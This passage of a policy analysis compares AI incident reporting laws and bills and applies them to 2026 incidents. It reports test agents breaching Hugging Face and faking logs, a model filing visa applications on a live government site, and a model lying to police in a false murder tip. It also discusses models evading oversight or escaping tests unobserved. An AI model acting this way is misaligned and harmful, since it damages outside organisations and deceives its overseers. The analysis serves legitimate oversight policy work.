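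OSHA applies the same division to injury records. A 2016 rule provided for publishing each workplace's injury data without personal details. It also strengthened protection for employees who report injuries, since the data are accurate only if workers feel free to report (ISHN made the same point in explaining the rule). OSHA (2023) later extended publication to data from records of individual injuries, and had to consider how readers might identify workers indirectly, since everyone in a workshop with a dozen employees knows who lost a finger. Naming companies also gives them a reason to report fewer incidents or give less detail. Airports and airlines kept reporting bird strikes under their own names, but those were largely blameless. Tesla has withheld its accounts of crashes even though the public can see that its cars were involved.

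Authorities can also delay release. The NTSB opens its docket once investigators have assembled the evidence, which gives them time to correct mistakes and remove private details. The Labor Department's 2020 instruction to OSHA also delayed release, which spared employers publicity over citations that might not survive an appeal. Delay deprives people exposed to a hazard of early warning. The NTSB reduced this harm after the Washington collision by issuing urgent recommendations before it had settled on a cause. Delay may also weaken deterrence. Johnson measured the effect of prompt press releases, and a release issued two years later, after the appeals, may not have the same effect on nearby factories.

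The fourth option is to send serious accidents and minor errors through separate channels. NASA passes accident reports to the NTSB with the names attached and keeps reports of ordinary mistakes confidential. Most people would accept that a death deserves more scrutiny than a misheard instruction, but somebody has to decide which events count as serious, and minor events can reveal a pattern before anyone dies. The FDA's programme also had separate channels. Device makers still had to report deaths publicly, but the agency put serious injuries in the private channel. Few people knew that channel existed, so researchers who found little in the public database had no reason to suspect that they were missing anything. An authority can easily avoid that harm by publishing the number of private reports it receives about each product, even if it publishes nothing else about them.

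## AI incident reporting rules and proposals: deadlines, triggers and secrecy

Incident reporting rules for AI mostly keep the reports private. A developer reports a serious incident to an authority, and the public gets at most an anonymised summary. In aviation, similar secrecy mainly protects pilots and controllers who describe their own mistakes. The AI rules require companies to report, so the secrecy mainly protects companies.

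Most of the US rules apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents, which each law or bill defines separately.

The EU's incident reporting duty for the largest AI models and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) are bills before the US House of Representatives. The White House has also demanded that AI companies disclose incidents, without waiting for Congress. The table gives the main terms as of December 2026.

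| Rule | Status | Who reports | Trigger and deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incident: "without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office | No routine publication | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
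| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Enacted, but postponed in practice | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Learning of a serious incident: 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulators | No routine publication | Set by each country |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | State emergency office; police or another public safety body within the 24 hours | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
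| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incident: 72 hours | New office in the financial regulator | Reports exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Frontier developers | Facts that support a reasonable belief: 72 hours. Imminent danger: 24 hours | Commerce Department; police for imminent danger | Anonymised yearly report to Congress from 2028 | $1 million per violation per day |
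| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Knowledge or reasonable belief: 7 days | Commerce Department | Nothing | $2 million per day |
| White House demand | Issued October 2026 | All AI companies | Incident involving the company's model: without delay | Organisations affected | What the company discloses | None stated |

Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits check whether a developer complies with its safeguards, but an auditor reading internal records might also find an incident the developer should have reported.

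### Europe's two duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold, poses this risk. Developers of these models must tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches on 2 August 2026.

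A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signs the code has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. It has ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

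A power cut probably has a shorter reporting deadline than a death because the disruption may still be spreading when the report arrives, which makes an early warning more useful to the regulator. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The supplier may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This resembles the US rule that an aircraft operator must preserve the wreckage.

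The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. It defines "indirectly" broadly. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and harms the patient, the supplier must report the incident. Few suppliers have to report yet, because Article 73 has little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

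Neither article requires anyone to publish the reports, and Article 78 obliges authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. This protection seems less absolute than the aviation rule under which the Dutch broadcaster RTL lost the MH17 case. Article 78 protects particular interests, such as trade secrets and national security, so the AI Office could probably publish a summary that respects them, though it has no duty to do so.

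### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report contains the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too.

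All frontier developers must report incidents, but the state can fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that trains a very large model would therefore break the law by not reporting, but the state could not fine it.

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials may pass the reports themselves to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

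Anonymising a summary is difficult when only a few companies could be its subject. The identification formula used earlier for pilots applies here too. If five companies are large enough to have had a certain kind of incident, a summary with no detail except that one of them lost control of a model gives readers a one in five chance of guessing which. Adding the month, or the fact that the model was writing software, may be enough to identify the company. The office may therefore publish little more than a count of incidents.

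New York's RAISE Act sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours and requires reports to go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. These reports are also exempt from public-records requests. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called this "reverse federalism" because similar state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts.

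Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill that would require AI companies to report incidents, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He withdrew it earlier in 2026. The federal government opposes state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order directed a Justice Department task force to challenge them.

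### What federal law already requires

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A September 2026 explainer by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, describes the existing duties. The SEC's four-day rule on material cyber incidents covers listed AI companies. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers about product safety.

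These laws protect investors, customers and people whose data companies hold, and the notices they require go directly to those groups. That makes them more open than any of the AI laws. But they apply only when an incident has consequences for one of those groups. A developer that sees alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and investors would not consider it important.

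The Trump administration did not at first fill this gap. Its framework for government review of the most advanced models before release has no process for publicly reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September. The White House kept the text secret. Officials showed the final version to company representatives in early August but did not let them copy or photograph it, so the people expected to follow it were largely relying on memory.

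On 9 October the White House changed its approach, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, required companies to disclose incidents and remedy the damage, in a statement first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the requirement as the task force's first "action".

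*AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, gives more of the statement's wording. The task force said companies must disclose incidents without delay, work with the organisations affected and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. It would not tolerate late reports, and it told Anthropic to be open with the public as well as with those affected. But the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

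"Without delay" also works less well here than in aviation. An airline can report a crash immediately because everyone agrees what a crash is, but an AI company first has to decide whether a model's odd behaviour is an incident. Companies may still obey, since few would want a public quarrel with the White House over national security, but a company that wanted to wait could plausibly claim to be still investigating.

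Oversight without a basis in statute can also end quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis on the Canary Institute's blog, gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 to investigate major computer intrusions much as the NTSB investigates crashes. The board's 2024 inquiry into an intrusion at Microsoft identified the causes and led to changes. But the board was created by executive order and could not compel evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon breach of telephone networks.

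### Voluntary schemes

The AI Incident Database collects reports without any government involvement. *Congress moves at tech pace* says it has catalogued roughly 1,600 failures since 2020, and could find none that had been investigated by anyone with the power to ask follow-up questions. The database draws mainly on press coverage and other public accounts, so it will rarely contain an incident that a developer has kept to itself.

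The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, has drafted a reporting scheme called SAFE, with graded deadlines and a provision for releasing findings. That provision would go further than the laws in force in Europe and California, which do not require accounts of individual incidents to be published. Participation would be voluntary, as in NASA's aviation scheme, but the foundation is a private body and could not offer relief from penalties as NASA could for pilots facing FAA penalties.

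### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June 2026. The draft combined safety rules with research funding, training programmes and other measures. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the frontier safety rules as a separate bill on 23 July. That bill sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, down from 15 days in the draft.

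The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period starts when a covered developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. This is a better trigger than a formal finding, which a company can delay. A developer could still dispute when it had enough facts, but a court could settle that from emails and logs.

The report goes to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security through a confidential channel, which members of the public may also use. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The Under Secretary may require more information by regulation and must review every developer's report, but need not review reports from the public. State attorneys general may ask to receive the reports, and those who do can sue developers that break the rules.

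Under the bill, officials must limit access to people with a specific need to know. But the section that creates the reporting duty does not exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no exemption. To withhold reports, Commerce would probably have to rely on the existing exemption for confidential business information. That exemption has been easy for companies to use since the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in the food stamp case, but it fits a developer's account of its own model better than a complaint from a member of the public. The confidentiality of copies held by state attorneys general would also depend on each state's public-records law.

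The annual report, due by January 2028, goes to Congress and the president and contains only anonymised, aggregated information. Large developers must also send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. These summaries could show officials how a developer sees its risks before anything goes wrong, though they depend on the developer looking for those risks.

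*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill gives Commerce no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents about an incident, so the department could do little to check the reports it received. The bill would create a counterpart to NASA's reporting system but not to the NTSB, which can compel evidence. Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but recipients of incident reports would not have to consider such an order. Only the independent verifiers that the very largest developers must hire would have to refer such risks to the department. They must do so within 72 hours.

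### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in June that deals only with reporting and leaves out audits and published safety plans. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to designate the models and developers covered, by capability or another threshold. Those developers would have seven days to report and would have to supplement their reports as they learned more. The department could order faster reporting of imminent or continuing risks. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill gives the department subpoena powers, though only to check compliance with the reporting rules.

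The AI Incident Reporting Act has by far the strongest secrecy provisions of the US proposals. It would exempt reports from the Freedom of Information Act and from every state and local disclosure law. It would bar anyone from using a report, or anything written solely to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. It would also bar any government from using the information to regulate that developer or bring enforcement action against it.

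In Reynard's terms, this is use immunity without transactional immunity. The developer can still be held liable for the underlying incident on the basis of information "obtained independently of the report". Officials may also use a report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty. The bill doesn't settle what counts as independent. Commerce may share reports with law enforcement agencies, which could use them as leads. If investigators follow a lead and find the same facts in the company's logs, a court would have to decide whether they obtained those facts independently.

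The ban on using reports to regulate also fits poorly with the bill's purpose. If Commerce learned from a report that one company's safeguards fail in a particular way, the bill would let it act to prevent harm to public safety. It is less clear whether Commerce could write a rule requiring that company to fix the safeguards, because the public safety provision could permit such a rule and the ban could forbid it.

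Congress would learn more than the public. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Moran's office, highlights a requirement that Commerce tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill's text sets a 30-day limit for other cases, but applies it to reports filed under a paragraph about supplements. Under a literal reading, Commerce would not have to pass on a routine first report until the developer added to it. This looks like a drafting error.

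### Which events count

The FRONTIER Act copies California's four-part definition of a critical safety incident with a few words removed. Under the California law, theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. The other two parts are almost the same in both. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The other is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

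Moran's bill goes further, covering attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, whether or not they succeed. It also expressly covers near misses. A developer must report an event that was reasonably likely to cause serious harm if only luck or someone else's action, rather than the developer's own safeguards, prevented that harm. Excluding events stopped by the developer's safeguards reduces the number of reports, but Commerce would not learn how often those safeguards had been the last line of defence.

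Five invented cases show how much depends on the wording. In each one, the model is large enough for every rule to apply.

| Invented case | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 5 days |
| A model leaves its test environment and does no damage | No | Probably, as loss of control | Yes, unless the test was designed to provoke it and does not indicate how the model would act in use | Only if it causes a serious security breach |
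| A model hides its actions from the developer's monitoring during normal work, raising catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if harm follows |
| A chatbot gives a wrong dose and one patient dies | No | No | No | Yes, within 10 days |
| A model gives useful help with a biological weapon to someone too unskilled to use it | No | No | Yes, as a near miss | No |

The European rules mainly cover harm to people, property and infrastructure, while the American rules cover what the model did or could do. A single death, which would prompt an investigation in aviation, therefore counts as an incident only in Europe, and a model deceiving its developer without hurting anyone counts only in the United States. A regulator that wanted early warning of both kinds of incident would need both definitions.

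The second case may matter most in practice, because the FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the phrase to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment, and recommends that Congress write that reading into the bill. Developers would presumably prefer a narrower one. The paper argues that if every escape is reportable, developers will have a reason to build models that don't try to escape. But developers could also reduce their reports by training against the escapes they catch, which might teach a model to escape only when nobody is watching. Either change would lead to fewer reports, so a falling count would not show which had happened. Hospitals and airlines have the same problem interpreting their own counts, but here the models may also be learning to avoid detection.

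Moran's bill may instead require too much reporting. Besides events, it lists capabilities, such as being able to find and exploit software flaws at a scale that could threaten national security. Unlike an event, a capability is ongoing and has no particular date. According to Axios, OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Under the bill, developers of such models might have to file a report on nearly every new product. Commerce would then have a good register of dangerous capabilities, but accidents would be hard to find in it.

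### Comparing the clocks and the fines

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a model disables part of its developer's monitoring in a way that qualifies under all three US definitions. An engineer notices strange logs on 20 March. By 22 March the security team has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and on 30 March a review confirms it. The FRONTIER Act would require a report by 25 March and Moran's bill by 29 March. California's law gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident, so the report would be due on 4 April if the engineer's observation counts as discovery and on 14 April if the confirmation does.

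None of these deadlines starts on 1 March, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one with good monitoring. The deadlines also make little difference to the public. If California's next annual summary appears in January 2028, the public will wait about nine months after the report for an anonymised mention of the event. A shorter deadline would probably not bring that mention forward, because the summary would come out on the same date.

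The fines differ more than the deadlines do. In the earlier example on immunity, reporting costs a company $1 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. If the state has a 5% chance of finding out otherwise, California's maximum fine of $1 million makes the average cost of silence $50,000, so a company that considered only money would keep quiet. The daily penalties in the federal bills could make reporting less expensive than silence. With the same 5% chance of being caught, after 30 days, the company would face a fine of up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act, or $1.5 million on average, and up to $60 million under Moran's bill, or $3 million on average. These figures assume the maximum fines, which regulators seldom impose, and that a court treats each day of silence as a separate violation. Even so, a daily fine is a sensible response to incidents that outsiders can rarely see.

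### Congress after the November elections

Neither federal bill is likely to become law in its present form. Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June, with no amendments (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the same committee and to the Science Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

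Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Moran will be in the minority party, but he co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats, which may give his near-miss clause a second chance.

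The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, and the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Under the rewrite that Trahan outlined on 19 November, however, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. She had not yet published the full text.

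At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on state rules, saying that three years "is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft. The summary of the July bill gives no end date, so the draft he criticised was, if anything, the milder version. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, replied that companies need a consistent national standard, partly because states may define AI products differently.

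His complaint has some merit for incident reporting. From January, a developer whose model causes a serious accident may have to notify California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours and the EU's AI Office within two to fifteen days, under definitions that do not match. But the burden is small for companies of this size, which could write one report to the strictest standard and send it to all three. Having several laws is a bigger problem for the authorities, because each may receive only some of the reports, and none can easily see what the others are missing since every report is confidential.

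## AI incidents of 2026 measured against the reporting rules

In 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which models under test had acted on outsiders' systems. Three can be dated fairly closely: a breach of the company Hugging Face, a batch of US visa applications and a false tip about a murder. The public did not learn of any of these through a mandatory report.

### The Hugging Face breach

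Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into part of its systems. The company detected the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that it had contacted law enforcement but did not know which model had driven the attack.

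The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it concluded that the activity was probably connected to the breach and told Hugging Face. It informed the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had.

OpenAI and Hugging Face may not have discovered the breach independently. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI was unaware of the breach until Hugging Face published its post. OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that its own security team had found the activity. The dates fit either account, since OpenAI detected the activity three days after the post.

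OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the tests, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to be stopped. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had compromised an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the breach of Hugging Face began. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

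A 72-hour reporting deadline counted from 5 July would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the breach. No rule in force clearly required a report at that point, because no outsider had yet come to serious harm. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during internal testing, and this case is a good argument for doing so. But a report filed at the deadline would have prevented the breach only if an official had read it within three days and persuaded OpenAI to keep the tests suspended.

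### California's decision

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

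Most of the law's definition clearly does not apply. Nobody died or was hurt, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The closest provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. Mission Local, drawing on an outside investigation, reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception may not apply. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the law sets no numerical threshold for that. The state's reading is defensible, but others were possible.

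Developers could easily have expected the breach to be reportable. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a law firm's summary, described a critical safety incident as model behaviour that causes or "materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control, and the breach probably fit that description.

If the incident had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovery to report it, or until 3 August counting from 19 July. By then OpenAI had already published its own account, almost two weeks earlier. Californians would not have seen the report, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies for legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. The report would mainly have given state officials a basis for asking questions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was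 unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't tell, because a company that files nothing may have had no qualifying incident.

The state's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, believes that his stricter 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered the breach. He has an obvious interest in that view, but OpenAI, which opposed the 2024 bill, has also called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

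### What OpenAI told the EU

European Commission officials said in late July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI's notice therefore arrived by 21 July, at most two days after the company detected the activity. The EU's voluntary code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due by 25 July if the period began when OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face.

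Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required a report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers say the Act doesn't cover testing because it exempts research. That exemption fits the internal prototype involved, which OpenAI never meant to release, better than it fits the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

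Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office later decided the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information.

The public knows about these exchanges between OpenAI and the Commission only because officials chose to mention them. In September, after four researchers revealed that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been using a German wiki as a noticeboard, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. He would not say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". In the RubyGems case, a spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*).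 Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

### The visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing submitted a real US government form on a live State Department website when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

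Accounts differ on the year of the visa applications. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates both batches to 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the batch of 19 to August 2025. The earlier date would mean that batch went undetected for more than a year. The year 2026 seems more likely, because TVN24 and Hoefer give the months without a year, which usually means the current year.

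According to the White House, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The company told the State Department on 8 October and the White House the next day. It also published a report that day, which named none of the outside organisations, at the request of some of them, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. A State Department official provided the number of visa applications.

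### The false homicide tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a message through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model wrote as if it were a witness who had seen someone matching the description near the scene. A filter marked the message as spam, and it never reached investigators.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met with them the following day. The police announced the incident on the morning of 9 October, before Anthropic published its report. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

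### Would a report have been due?

The table shows how each rule would have applied if it had been in force at the time, assuming that Anthropic found the visa applications on 28 September, the day it found the tip.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | False tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state | No | No |
| EU AI Act, with the code's deadlines | Yes, by 25 July, unless the research exemption applies | No | No |
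| White House demand | Yes, without delay | Yes, without delay | Yes, without delay |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Probably, by 23 July | Possibly, by 1 October | Probably not |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Probably, by 27 July | Possibly, by 5 October | Probably not |

New York's law is not included because it does not take effect until January. Whether the visa applications must be reported under the FRONTIER Act depends on whether "loss of control" includes a model using the wrong website. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it depends on whether sending a false application through a public form counts as unauthorised access. The White House called the incidents "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, which would support reporting them, but the form is open to anyone.

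Someone else's spam filter stopped the tip, but this probably doesn't count as a near miss under the AI Incident Reporting Act, which limits near misses to events that were reasonably likely to cause serious harm. The police say that staff vet every tip before anyone follows it up, so a false one would probably have wasted some time and gone no further.

In mid-October, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published voluntary federal guidance. Hoefer explains that it instead defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or human oversight, whether or not outsiders are affected. The visa applications look like a control incident if they were significant enough. The tip is a harder case. Anthropic had told the model never to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden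 it to submit forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model may therefore not have broken any explicit limit, even though it lied to the police.

The public would not have seen the text of any report required by the laws and bills in the table. Those rules also generally don't require a company to tell the affected organisation. A developer could have complied with the FRONTIER Act by telling the Commerce Department about the visa applications, without contacting the State Department. Only the White House demand requires companies to notify those affected, and it sets no fixed deadline, so it is unclear whether the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police would count as a delay.

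### Where the time went

The table below divides the time before the public learned of each incident into detection, reporting and publication, in days. Reporting here runs from detection until the developer told the affected organisation, because the public record has the best dates for that step. It includes any time the developer spent working out what had happened.

| Incident | Detection | Reporting | Publication | Total |
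|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, from 11 July | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Visa applications, August | 28–58 | 10 | 1 | 39–69 |
| Visa application, May | 120–150 | 10 | 1 | 131–161 |
| False tip | 72 | 9 | 2 | 83 |

The figures are ranges because the exact dates of the visa applications are missing. Detection accounted for at least 70% of the wait in every case, and for 87% in the case of the tip. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the tip, Anthropic would have told the police six days sooner. If it had checked the test's records within a week, it would have found the tip 65 days sooner.

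Anthropic found most of the cases in its October report through a review of past test records that it began in July. It looked first at cybersecurity tests, then for incidents of similar severity elsewhere, and finally for milder ones. This order was sensible, but it meant finding the least harmful incidents last. When an incident does little damage, the developer may be the only party able to detect it. The police and the State Department both received the forms but apparently did not know that a model had sent them, whereas Hugging Face, which was under attack, noticed within days.

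The ten days for the Hugging Face breach are how long the public waited for an explanation. After five days, people knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was.

### What the companies named and left out

OpenAI named itself, Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol and the maker of the software its agents had exploited, but not the prototype responsible for most of the activity. It also did not name four other services where agents had used people's exposed credentials, and said it was notifying the owners directly. Its technical report identifies staff by role, such as the on-call responders who let the tests continue in June, much as an aviation investigation report identifies a crew.

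The larger omission concerns OpenAI's decisions. The company let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. According to Mission Local, the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what its staff knew in June and why they did not stop the tests. OpenAI could let investigators examine those questions and still keep the responders' names private.

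Anthropic named the model that wrote the tip but, when quoting the message, replaced the street with a bracketed description. The police did not say which murder the tip concerned. Those omissions did the public little harm, since a street name could have identified the victim. Leaving out the agencies' names did more harm. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had acted on federal, state and local government websites, but readers could identify the State Department and the Philadelphia police only because both came forward.

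## Which protections fit AI developers, their staff and their users

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves most of what they told the public about their 2026 incidents. People who want a rule to govern those decisions often propose copying aviation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Aviation protects people who report their own mistakes.
2. The protection brings in reports that would otherwise never arrive, and the industry learns from them.
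3. AI developers resemble those people in the ways that matter.
4. The law should therefore protect AI developers who report.

McGregor (2026) makes much the same argument in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, wants the AI field to copy the "blameless safety culture" that he credits for aviation's record. The Danish and American evidence gives the second step some support, but the third step is much weaker.

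### Where AI developers differ from pilots

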